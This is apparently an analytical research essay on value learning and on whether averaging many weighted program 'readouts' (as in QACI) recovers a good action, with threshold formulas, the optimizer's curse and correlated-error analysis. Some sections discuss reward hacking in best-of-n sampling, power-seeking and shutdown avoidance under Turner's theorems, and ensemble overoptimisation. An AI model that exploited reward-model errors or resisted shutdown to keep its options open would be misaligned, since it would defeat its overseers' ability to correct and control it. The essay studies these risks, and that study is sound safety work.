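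The theorem applies to an observer who sees only the choices. An observer who also sees the results can tell the two types apart. Intervening can help too, at least with confirmation bias, where the person tends to overlook failures of an option they already believe in. When Biechy and colleagues made an option fail repeatedly, unbiased simulated users gave it up and biased ones kept choosing it. After 16 to 27 rounds, an observer could tell them apart about 95% of the time. The same test can fail to detect a fixed bias, for instance when the person never mistakes a failure for a success. Whether watching alone could expose confirmation bias is still an open question. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures too disruptive for real users, and would prohibit fabricating results.

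Bias is worse than noise only when nobody knows the right answers. Schwarzer and colleagues trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using simulated robot tasks with known rewards. Some demonstrations were noisy, and others were consistently wrong, such as an arm that reached for the mirror image of its goal. The network did substantially better with the consistent errors, because it could learn to reverse them, whereas noise destroys information. The method works only if people err in the same way during training and use. It also requires correct rewards to train on, which the simulator supplied but nobody has for human values as a whole.

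### What can break the tie

Most methods for inferring rewards already contain some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what is good for them. One of its two models assumes that their average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. In most cases this rules out the mirror-image reading, in which a person always does the opposite of what they want, because such a person never improves. It also rules out any real person with a lasting bias.

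A less demanding option is to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think she has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob and call because she thinks he will win and enjoy it. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet both fit her action. Her decision procedure can distinguish them. She is after the money if it estimates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, and after Bob if it estimates the odds from his manner and calls when she is likely to lose.

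*Beyond algorithmic equivalence* applies the idea to anchoring, where a random number shifts a person's valuation of an object. Suppose the valuation combines how much they need the object, how it compares with similar objects, and how they feel when they see it. If the random number enters through the estimate of need, it is an error, since it has no bearing on need. If it enters through the feelings, it might be a genuine, if odd, preference. One commenter doubted that internal structure adds anything, because the differences should show up in behaviour under the right inputs. The reply was that this holds for tidy diagrams but becomes much harder with messier ones, and that brain scans could help an AI that can't test every possible input.

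Knowing a system's internal structure doesn't always determine what it values. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an early informal version of the argument, describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. Perhaps the switch coerces it, frees it from a constraint, or changes its tastes. The machine's entire program is known, and it is consistent with all three explanations. A commenter objected that such a machine has no more preferences than a retractable pen, unlike a chess computer, which predicts the results of its moves and picks the one it values most. People seem to be somewhere in between. An observer also can't interpret a diagram like Alice's without knowing what each part of the brain represents, and even then must assume that an influence on the estimate of need is an error and not a wish. A simplicity prior doesn't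 include that assumption, so whoever sets the weights has to add it.

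## How strong the signal must be for an average to recover it

In the small election, ten informative readouts out of 100 beat a single rival action about 93% of the time, but a thousand rivals only about 15%. One formula explains the difference and also covers readouts with unequal weights. It assumes that meaningless readouts err independently and that none of them gives scores far larger than the rest. Both assumptions can fail, so the results here are close to the best case.

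### Deriving the threshold

Suppose one action is good. The informative readouts have a combined weight of p and score the good action above every other by D, so they add pD to its lead in the average.

The meaningless readouts score every action at random. Let s be the standard deviation of their scores, which measures how far a typical score lies from the mean. When independent errors add up, their squares add, so the squared noise in an action's average score is s² times the sum of the squared weights. The *effective number of readouts* is

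Neff = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

and the noise in the average has a standard deviation of s/√Neff. (Strictly, the sum should include only the meaningless readouts, but this hardly matters when p is small.) If N readouts have equal weights, Neff is simply N. If one readout has 10% of the weight and a million others share the rest, Neff is only 100, so the million readouts average out noise no better than 100 equal ones would.

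The good action has to score higher than the rival whose score is raised most by chance. A sum of many small independent errors roughly follows a bell curve, and the chance of landing more than t standard deviations above the mean falls about as fast as e^(−t²/2). Among M actions, we should expect about M × e^(−t²/2) to score that high by chance. This number falls to one when t reaches √(2 ln M), where ln is the natural logarithm. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the classical result that the highest of M such draws is on average at most √(2 ln M) standard deviations above the mean, and gets close to that limit when M is large.

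The average therefore recovers the good action if

pD > s × √(2 ln M / Neff)

In the small election, readouts approved or rejected each action, so D was 1 and s was 0.5. With 100 readouts and a thousand rivals, the formula requires about 19 informative readouts, but there were only ten.

### A million readouts

Take a million equally weighted readouts whose scores lie between 0 and 1. If the meaningless ones are equally likely to give any score in that range, s is about 0.29. Let the informative ones give the good action 1 and everything else 0.5, so that D is 0.5. The number of informative readouts required then depends only on how many actions there are:

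| Actions | Luckiest action, in standard deviations | Informative readouts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 2,100 |
| 1 million | 5.3 | 3,000 |
| All strings of 100 bits | 11.8 | 6,800 |
| All strings of 1,000 bits | 37.2 | 21,500 |
| All strings of 10,000 bits | 117.7 | 68,000 |

Choosing among all strings of 1,000 bits, of which there are about 10³⁰¹, takes only about seven times as many informative readouts as choosing among a million actions. This is because the highest score an action is likely to get by luck grows only with the square root of an action's length in bits, although the number of actions doubles with each bit.

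The threshold is gradual. With a million actions and 3,000 informative readouts, the good action wins only about 65% of the time, because noise may lower its score. Raising that to 95% takes about 3,800 readouts. With 1,000-bit actions the change is proportionally more abrupt, and going from 21,500 to 22,400 readouts is enough for the same improvement.

As in the elections, the number required grows only with the square root of the total. With 100 million readouts and 1,000-bit actions, 215,000 are required, or 0.2% of the total instead of 2%.

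The formula can also be turned around to find how wide a search a given signal can support:

ln M < (pD)² × Neff / (2s²)

If 3,000 of a million readouts are informative, the average can support a choice among about 700,000 actions. With 10,000 informative readouts, it can support a choice among all strings of about 216 bits. Tripling the signal allows actions to be nine times as long, measured in bits.

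### When the noise stops cancelling

A wide enough search will find an action on which the meaningless readouts happen to agree. Suppose 20 readouts each approve or reject every action at random, independently and with equal probability. The chance that all 20 approve a particular action is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If there are 2²⁰ actions to choose from, the chance that at least one gets all 20 approvals is about 63%. Averaging doesn't help in that case, because that action gets the highest possible score, just as it would with only one readout.

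The same happens whenever the length of the action in bits approaches Neff. With a million readouts and actions of a million bits, the luckiest action averages about 0.82 on the meaningless readouts, although their scores for a typical action average 0.5. The informative readouts would need about 44% of the weight to beat it. (I.e. nearly half of the readouts would have to be correct, which defeats the purpose of averaging over mostly meaningless ones.)

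A million bits is 125 kilobytes, which is small for a computer program. Leake and Persson define QACI's actions as a finite set of bitstrings but leave the length open. A 1,000-bit command is about 125 characters of text, which could be enough to download and start something larger. A complete one-megabyte program has eight million bits, so the effective number of readouts would have to be far above eight million.

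### Which actions count

M counts only actions whose noise is independent. If two commands differ only by a blank space, most readouts based on what commands do will give them the same score, so the second command adds no extra chance of a high score by luck. M may therefore be much smaller than the number of bitstrings. But a readout based only on the command's bits could give the two commands completely different scores.

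Good actions may also be numerous. Then the luckiest good action has to beat the luckiest bad one, so luck helps both sides. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this contest for a language model that generates many answers, of which some are correct. Applied to an average over readouts, with G good actions among M, their approach gives

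pD > (s/√Neff) × (√(2 ln(M − G)) − √(2 ln G))

If only 100 of an action's 1,000 bits must be right and the other 900 don't affect how good it is, the number of informative readouts needed out of a million drops from 21,500 to about 1,100. If one action in a million is good, it drops to about 220, far fewer than the 3,000 needed to find a single good action in a set of only a million. In a huge set, the top scores lie so far out on the bell curve that a slight advantage makes an action much more likely to be among them.

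This result is fragile because it depends on good and bad actions having equally noisy scores. The luckiest bad action is 37 standard deviations above the mean, so if the noise on bad actions is 1% larger, the luckiest of them gains another 0.37 standard deviations. This raises the requirement from 220 to about 430. If the noise is 10% larger, the requirement rises to about 2,400.

There is some reason to expect a difference like this. A meaningless readout may give similar scores to all actions that leave the world nearly unchanged, while the scores for actions that transform it may vary widely from one readout to another. If the good actions are cautious and many of the bad ones are drastic, the drastic ones have noisier average scores, so they take more of the top places.

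### Simplicity weights

So far, every readout has had the same weight. Under a simplicity prior, adding readouts does much less to reduce the noise.

Take all programs written in bits, with 2^L programs of each length L. If each had a weight of 2^(−L), every length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. The weights therefore have to fall faster. With a weight of 2^(−2L), the programs of length L have a total weight of 2^(−L), and the sum over all lengths from one bit up is exactly 1. The sum of the squared weights is

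2¹ × 2⁻⁴ + 2² × 2⁻⁸ + 2³ × 2⁻¹² + … = 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

so infinitely many readouts have an effective number of only 7. The two one-bit programs have half of all the weight, and the programs with more than ten bits, though infinite in number, share less than a thousandth of it.

Changing the details of the prior has little effect on the effective number, Neff. If each symbol of a program is 0, 1 or a stop mark with equal probability, Neff is again exactly 7. If the total weight of programs of length L falls only as 1/L², which gives long programs a much larger share, Neff is about 5. Leake and Persson require only that their simplicity weights favour simpler objects, never equal zero and sum to 1. Even so, any prior that meets these conditions has a heaviest readout, and Neff can't exceed 1 divided by the square of that readout's weight.

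With Neff at 7, a choice among a million actions already involves more bits than there are effective readouts. The formula would therefore require an impossible share of the weight, more than 100%, to be informative. This happens because the formula assumes a bell curve, which has no upper limit, while the scores here cannot exceed 1. With that cap included, informative readouts would need roughly 40% of the weight for a million actions and nearly half for 1,000-bit actions.

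### What a filter can do

Very short programs can't do much, so a test may remove them. QACI counts only programs that find a particular long random file, and a program of one or two bits is unlikely to do so. Suppose that every program shorter than L₀ bits fails the test and all the longer ones pass. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the effective number is

Neff = 3.5 × 2^(L₀)

which is enormous even for modest values of L₀. With L₀ at 100, it is about 4 × 10³⁰, so the length of the action is no longer a problem.

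The problem is now the weight of the correct programs. A single correct program of length L₀ has a weight of 2^(−L₀−1), which halves with every bit added to L₀, while the noise falls only by a factor of √2. The table compares them for 1,000-bit actions, with s and D as before:

| Shortest program that passes | Total informative weight needed | Weight of one correct program of that length | Correct programs of that length needed |
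|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 24,000 |
| 50 bits | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 770 million |
| 100 bits | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |

In the last row, the informative readouts need only a hundred-trillionth of the weight, but a single correct program falls short of that by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. A stricter filter that excludes more short programs makes the shortfall worse unless the number of correct programs also grows.

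There could be that many correct programs, since a 100-bit program that ignores 55 of its bits has 2⁵⁵, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, variants. But wrong programs can also ignore bits. All the variants of one wrong program count as a single heavily weighted readout, so the effective number of readouts is lower than the formula gives. Ignored bits therefore make the signal recoverable only if the wrong programs that pass the test need roughly twice as many working bits as the correct ones.

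The correct program could also be much shorter than the rest. If all the meaningless programs that pass have at least 100 bits, one correct program of 72 bits is enough to recover the good action, even with no variants. Its weight is 2⁵⁶ times that of a 100-bit program. A correct program of 73 bits is slightly too long. In general, under this prior, a lone correct program must be about a quarter shorter than the shortest meaningless one.

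QACI probably doesn't have such a gap. The decoder that reads most new questions backwards is only slightly longer than a correct one, and many other small changes to a correct decoder should also produce wrong ones of similar length. So QACI's best chance of working is if correct programs are numerous compared with these near misses, and it isn't obvious how to count them.

The real requirement may be somewhat lower, because noise that the AI can't predict doesn't affect its choice.

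### The optimizer's curse

The action with the highest estimated value also tends to be worse than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) describe this problem for decision analysts in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if the estimate for each option is right on average, an option is more likely to be recommended when its estimate happens to be too high.

In the simplest example, the true value of every option is zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85 with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The approximation √(2 ln M), where M is the number of options, gives 2.15 for ten options, so it is too strict for short lists. For a million options it gives 5.26, while the correct figure is about 4.86.

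Ben-Haim (2019) gives the short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winning option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. The winner's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. The best option's estimate equals its true value on average, so the winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

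An analyst can be disappointed without having chosen wrongly. If all the options are equally good, the analyst is disappointed on average but loses nothing by the choice. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1. The analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding an error in their simulation. With true values of −3, 0 and 3, the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time, and the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

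A high winning score in an average over readouts is therefore poor evidence that the signal has survived. In the earlier example with a million readouts and 1,000-bit actions, the winning action scores about 0.511 when none of the readouts is informative, which is about the same as the good action scores when 21,500 of them are.

Errors can also be correlated across options. If several plans for an oil field rely on the same estimate of its reserves, an error in that estimate raises or lowers the value of all of them together. Smith and Winkler show that this reduces the disappointment. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The analyst overestimates the winner 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they are identical. Similarly, a readout that raises its scores equally for every action does not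 change the ranking.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior expectation of the options' mean value and how much they really differ, then moves each estimate towards that mean, moving noisier estimates further. If true values and errors vary equally, an estimate four points above the mean should come down to two points above it.

This correction removes the bias from the expected values, but it often can't recover a signal lost in the noise. If all actions start from the same expectation and their scores are equally noisy, the correction shrinks every score by the same proportion, so the order stays the same. It can change the order if drastic actions have noisier scores than cautious ones, since it then shrinks the drastic ones more. It could also help if the AI has a default action of known value, such as doing nothing, because the winner's corrected score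 might be too low to justify acting. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get the necessary probabilities. That is harder here, because a prior over how good actions really are would already contain some of the information that the readouts are supposed to provide.

### Choosing the best of many samples

Machine-learning researchers have measured the effect of wide searches in best-of-n experiments. A language model generates n answers to a question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. These experiments test what happens when a score that is only partly right is used to choose from more and more answers. They don't test averaging over meaningless readouts, because a reward model is a single trained scorer.

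*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on the answers a language model typically gives but inaccurate on the ones best-of-N selects. Checking the reward model on typical answers would not reveal this problem.

Yano and colleagues used 2,878 pairs of a language model and a problem, usually in mathematics or programming, with 10,000 answers for each pair. They scored the answers with several reward models and simulated best-of-n for n up to 8,192. With one of the better reward models, overall accuracy rose from 33% at n = 32 to 39% at n = 8,192. In cases of reward hacking, where the search exploited errors in the scores, accuracy fell from 16% to 5%. More than half of that fall came in the last doubling of n.

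Their explanation is that correct answers usually have higher scores on average, but wrong answers often have more widely spread ones. With few samples the averages matter most, and with many samples the spread does. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the luckiest wrong answer catches up with the luckiest correct one at about

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

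Suppose that correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones. Then n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead, n* is only about 7.

Yano and colleagues report that correct answers had the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread in about 71% of cases. Overall accuracy still rose, presumably because n* was beyond 8,192 for many of those cases. They also tested a rule that estimates n* from the scores alone and stops sampling when n reaches it. At the largest budget, the rule used 28% fewer samples and left overall accuracy at 39%. It raised accuracy in the hacking cases from 5% to 9%, which recovered only a small part of what the search had lost.

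How hard one should search also depends on how much the scorer knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used its preferences to train much smaller ones. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. In theory, with C comparisons and a search effort of K, the gain grows roughly as

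√(min(ln C, K))

where K is about ln n − 1 for large n. Once K exceeds ln C, searching harder brings no further benefit and may do harm. The measured gains followed √(ln C) closely for all three sizes of small model, and the fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the preferences were free of noise. For the smallest model, though, a curve in ln C fitted almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth.

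The gain grows so slowly that, under the theoretical law, doubling it when data is the limit requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Averaging over readouts scales better if the noise is independent, because tripling the effective number of readouts triples the length of action that the same informative share can support. But the simplicity weights determine that effective number, and adding longer programs hardly changes it.

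### If the search is too wide

When noise outweighs the signal in the average, the highest-scoring command may be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the readouts score. If meaningless readouts score commands only as strings, the winner is in effect a random string, which would almost certainly produce an error message if run as a Linux command. If they score what the commands lead to, the winner is a command that is good at achieving some arbitrary outcome.

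Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a similar distinction. An agent that acts at random is useless but fairly safe, because it takes skill to cause great harm. A very capable agent that pursues a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, with a result that is bad for nearly everyone. They prove a lower bound on how much a goal must reflect the designer's true preferences if a highly capable agent is to pursue it safely:

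bits needed ≥ d / α

Here α is the highest chance the agent could have of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The term d measures how far safe performance is above what the best arbitrary goal would achieve. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, safe performance is 0.5, and the best arbitrary goal achieves about 0.01. Then d is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome is attainable more than one time in a million, the goal must contain at least 2.3 million bits about the designer's preferences, because it has to rank enough outcomes correctly that a good one is within reach.

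The bound assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of others. This is unrealistic, since a person who dislikes one kind of disaster probably dislikes similar ones. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the result to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that the requirement could still be very large.

They also prove that a goal containing very little information can still be useful if the agent optimises weakly enough. Under a mild condition, for any positive number of bits, some goal with that much information does better than acting without information at some level of optimisation. In the threshold formula, this means reducing M until the signal exceeds the luck. With 3,000 informative readouts in a million, an AI that considered 700,000 candidate actions would probably choose well, while one that considered every 1,000-bit string probably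 would not. But if good actions are rarer than one in 700,000, the smaller search would usually contain none.

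## Errors that many readouts share

When averaging a million readouts to choose among a million actions, about 3,000 informative readouts are enough if the meaningless ones err independently. If the meaningless readouts share even a small part of their error, the number needed can rise above 200,000, and adding more readouts barely lowers the share that must be informative.

### Independence and shared error

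A readout is a fixed program, so its scores vary randomly only because we pick the action at random. Let e₁ be readout 1's score for that action minus its average score over all actions, and define e₂ the same way for readout 2. The two readouts are *independent* if knowing e₁ doesn't help predict e₂. Their *correlation* is the average of e₁ × e₂ over all actions, divided by s², where s is again the standard deviation of a readout's scores. Identical readouts have a correlation of 1, independent ones 0, and exact opposites −1.

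In a large set, the error of readout i on action *a* has two parts:

eᵢ(*a*) = c(*a*) + uᵢ(*a*)

Here c(*a*), the *shared error*, is the average error on *a* across all the meaningless readouts, and uᵢ(*a*) is the rest of readout i's error. Averaging removes the u terms but leaves c(*a*) at full size, so an action with a high c(*a*) can win however many readouts there are. So in a large set, requiring that meaningless readouts favour no action in common is much the same as requiring that they err independently. Both mean that c(*a*) must be close to zero for every action.

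### The variance floor

Suppose N meaningless readouts have equal weights and an average pairwise correlation of r. The variance of their mean is the sum over all N² pairs of readouts, divided by N². Each of the N readouts paired with itself contributes s², and each of the other N(N − 1) pairs contributes rs² on average. The total is

variance of the mean = s² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the same formula for AI agents that vote on an answer. As N grows, the second term, which comes from independent errors, vanishes, but the first, which comes from shared errors, stays. If r is the correlation between any two readouts' errors, N readouts average out noise only as well as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones, and this number never exceeds 1/r.

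With a correlation of 0.01 between readouts' errors, a hundred readouts are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, a thousand are equivalent to about 91, and adding more can never bring the total above 100. A correlation this small is hard to notice. Two coin-flipping readouts with a correlation of 0.01 agree on 50.5% of actions instead of 50%, and distinguishing that from chance would take a comparison on roughly 40,000 actions.

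The table applies this to a million readouts and a million actions, with the same scores as in the earlier threshold calculation and a shared error assumed to follow a bell curve.

| Average correlation | Independent readouts that a million are worth | Limit for any number of readouts | Informative share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | none | 0.3% |
| 0.0001 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 3% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 23% |

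The formula also covers near-copies. In the small election, the 90 coin-flippers form nine families of ten. About a tenth of the pairs are copies and the rest are independent, so the average correlation is about 0.1, and the formula gives nine independent readouts, one for each family.

### Disagreement in ensembles

Machine-learning researchers often train several models for one task and average their outputs. They call such a group an ensemble. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied ensembles of neural networks that predict a number. If the true value is y, member i predicts mᵢ with weight wᵢ, and the weighted average prediction is m, then

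(m − y)² = Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − y)² − Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m)²

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby call ambiguity. Suppose the true value is 10. Two equally weighted members that predict 8 and 12 have an average squared error of 4 and a disagreement of 4, so the ensemble's squared error is 0. Members that predict 12 and 14 have an average squared error of 10 and a disagreement of 1, so the ensemble's squared error is 9.

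This agrees with the variance formula. In a large set of meaningless readouts, the average squared error is s² and the disagreement is (1 − r)s², so subtracting the disagreement leaves rs².

One can measure how much the readouts disagree without knowing any true values, because disagreement depends only on their predictions. But disagreement alone doesn't show that their average is accurate. Meaningless readouts may disagree greatly, but then their individual errors are also very large on average, and the accuracy of the averaged prediction depends on the small difference between the two quantities.

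### Juries that see the same evidence

Condorcet's theorem on majority voting also assumes independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that secret ballots don't guarantee it. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar will mislead many of them at once. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, say this is arguably the situation in every courtroom and in many expert panels.

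When jurors share the same evidence, a larger jury can still be more accurate than a smaller one, but only up to a limit. Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of cases and is misleading in the other 10%. If each juror is right 80% of the time when the evidence is good and 20% of the time when it is misleading, a single juror is right 74% of the time overall. As the jury grows, the accuracy of its majority verdict rises toward 90% but no further, because a large jury is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading.

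A group whose members are only slightly better than chance is much more fragile. In one classical model that the encyclopedia describes, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability q and otherwise judges independently. Let each independent judgement be right with probability p. If the leader is wrong, a voter is right with probability (1 − q)p, and this falls below one half once

q > 1 − 1/(2p)

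In the earlier election with 100 informative readouts in 10,000, p is 50.5% for a readout drawn at random, so the limit on q is just under 1%. If q is above that limit, the majority of a very large electorate will be right only when the leader is, which is 50.5% of the time.

### Where a shared error could come from

Meaningless readouts can resemble each other because they contain the same code or track the same thing, such as a fly. In QACI, they may also depend on the same person. Many faulty programs would find the right file on the right computer but scramble the question, so the same person opens a file of unreadable data in each resulting world. If that person always saves the same signed reply, a great many readouts will contain it.

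People could agree in advance to answer unreadable data with a function that gives every action the same score. The readouts that scramble the question would then mostly be flat, and so fairly harmless. This wouldn't help with wrong locations where nobody reads the file.

Unrelated goals could also lead to a common preference because of how the world works. Money, energy and computers are useful for making both paperclips and staples, and an AI that has shut down can make neither.

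### Random goals and power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study Markov decision processes, mathematical models of an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each one. In their main example, the agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right, and it can't reverse any of these moves. The three options lead to four states where it can stay forever: shutdown, one state on the left and two on the right.

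Suppose that the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. Take any four different rewards. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four places, and the shutdown state gets the highest one in only six. Shutting down is therefore best in at most a quarter of the assignments. (It can be less, because the agent can also alternate between two states on the left.)

The general proof pairs every reward function that makes shutting down best with one that makes going right better than shutting down. Swapping the first function's rewards for shutdown and for a place on the right gives the second.

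The theorem requires a symmetry in the environment. Some relabelling of the states must turn the long-run outcomes available after one action into part of the larger set available after another. The two sets must also not overlap with the agent's other options. Under these conditions, any reward function can be permuted by attaching the same rewards to different states, and at least as many of these permutations favour the action with more outcomes as favour the other. This count treats all permutations equally.

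In the example with two rooms, the original theorem showed that at least half of the permutations favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises that lower bound to three-quarters. More symmetries make the tendency stronger. In the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

### Averaging goals or averaging advice

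Whether this tendency affects an average over readouts depends on what the AI averages. In a simpler case, the AI can shut down, or it can stay on and bring about either outcome P or outcome Q. Each meaningless readout gives a random score between 0 and 1 to each of the three outcomes (shutdown, P and Q).

| What the AI averages | Shut down | Stay on |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of complete plans | 0.50 | 0.50 for P, 0.50 for Q |
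| Votes for the best first step | 33% | 67% |
| Best score still reachable after the first step | 0.50 | 0.67 |

If the AI averages the scores of complete plans, the random goals cancel and every plan gets the same average. If each readout instead votes for a first step, two-thirds of them vote to stay on. If each readout scores a first step by the best outcome it leaves open, staying on again comes out ahead. Turner and colleagues use an average of this last type to define power, and their figures for one and two available outcomes are also 1/2 and 2/3. If staying on left a hundred outcomes available, 99% of the readouts would vote for it and the best reachable score would average 0.99.

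Now suppose that informative readouts hold 10% of the weight and rate shutting down one point above either alternative. If we compare average scores for complete plans, shutting down wins by 0.1. If the readouts vote, shutting down gets 40% of the vote and staying on gets 60%. If we average each readout's best reachable score, the meaningless readouts add 0.15 to staying on, so staying on wins by 0.05. Adding more readouts would only make these results more certain.

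Scoring each option by the best outcome reachable from it is misleading when the scores are averaged across readouts, because the average counts incompatible futures. Suppose one readout favours outcome P and another favours outcome Q. The first scores the AI staying on as if P will follow, and the second scores it as if Q will follow, but only one of these can happen. The AI avoids this mistake if it averages the readouts' goals first and then plans.

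Opposite goals can require the same first step. Someone who wants a room as hot as possible and someone who wants it as cold as possible disagree about every temperature, but both want control of the thermostat. Averaging their scores gives every temperature the same score, but their votes on who should control the thermostat don't cancel out.

In the simplest version of QACI, the AI issues a single command, so readouts that score what would really happen after it are scoring complete plans. Meaningless readouts need not do this. Some could score a command by the resources it secures or by how many options it leaves open.

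The scores that meaningless readouts give to complete plans also fail to cancel in the average if the readouts' goals aren't symmetric. Suppose 100 such readouts each score a plan by the square root of the share of resources it spends on a particular product, with a different product for each readout. Leaving the resources alone scores zero, spending everything on one product gives an average score of 0.01, and splitting the resources equally gives an average of 0.1. If these readouts have 90% of the weight, they add 0.09 to the overall score of a plan that seizes all the resources and divides them equally. With a million different products, the average for an equal split falls to 0.001, unless a tiny share is enough to satisfy each goal.

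### Objections to the power theorem

Turner and colleagues warn that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Their theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe fully, and learned behaviour is rarely optimal. An action that gives the agent more power also isn't always the best one for most reward functions. In one environment they construct, it is best for only a third of random reward functions.

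Thorstad (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. A count of permuted goals is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave, because agents don't get their goals by random permutation. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could in principle have had the reversed preference and robbed her, but that doesn't mean it could easily have happened. Turner and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

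The objection is much weaker for meaningless readouts, because nobody trained them toward sensible goals. But a simplicity prior doesn't treat all permutations equally either. A function that rewards an unchanged world may need only a short program, while a permutation that scatters its rewards over millions of states may need a very long one. So the theorem gives a reason to suspect a shared preference for keeping options open, but it can't show how much weight the readouts with that preference have.

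Thorstad also imagines designers replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. Each state might represent counting a different sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could remove the danger by adding more of these states. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep and another, but that reply implies that counting states is also a poor guide to behaviour in the original problem.

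The first possibility is more realistic than it sounds for meaningless readouts. A program that scores raw patterns in a computer's memory could easily give one sheep a far higher score than another. The shared preference might therefore be for something harmless, if harmless states are the most common ones the AI can choose between.

Finally, Thorstad distinguishes wanting some power from wanting enough to disempower humanity. Money helps with most of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could even close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. The point about options also applies to readouts, but the bank example doesn't, because a meaningless readout includes no concern for other people.

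### Ensembles of reward models

Experiments with reward models show how much averaging helps when the models being averaged share some errors. A reward model is trained to predict which answers people prefer, so it is an informative readout with errors.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of set-up as Aouad and colleagues, but treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. Each ensemble combined five much smaller reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. A language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and the ensemble chose the one it scored highest. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles improved the true score of the chosen answers by up to about 30%. When the researchers reversed a random 25% of the training preferences to imitate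 disagreement among human raters, the improvement reached about 75%.

With the reversed preferences, however, taking the plain average of the five scores did not prevent overoptimisation, in which the true score starts to fall as the search widens. More cautious ways of combining the scores did. All five members had learned from the same reversed preferences, which may partly explain why the plain average failed.

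In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether more varied ensemble members help. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then trained each version as a reward model five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. These were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

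For summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared the summary each method chose with one from the original language model. It rated the chosen summary better 85.3% of the time for the average single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% for an ensemble whose members were pretrained with different seeds. Changing the pretraining seed therefore made the errors more independent than changing only the seed for later training.

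Different pretraining didn't make the reward models independent enough. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to score well on these ensembles, they found five kinds of distortion that the ensembles failed to prevent. An assistant started giving about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the answers so far from the original data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. The shared error was thus hard to see on ordinary answers and became large only under optimisation.

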